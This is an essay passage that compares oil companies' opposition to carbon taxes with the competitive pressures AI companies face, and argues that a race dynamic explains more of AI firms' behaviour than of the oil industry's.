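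The oil companies probably did not face the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, in which both firms prefer joint restraint to a race. A carbon tax reduces every producer's sales and gives the revenue to the government, so producers could all be worse off even if none gained an advantage over the others. They could also organise, as the Global Climate Coalition showed. Competition made it harder for one company to leave the oil business, but it does not explain why so many opposed rules that applied to all of them.

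Competition could explain more of what AI companies do than of what oil companies did. An oil company that produces less this year can usually sell the same oil later, whereas an AI company that falls behind may never catch up if an early lead proves decisive. AI leaders have also asked for common limits, while Raymond opposed such limits for oil companies.
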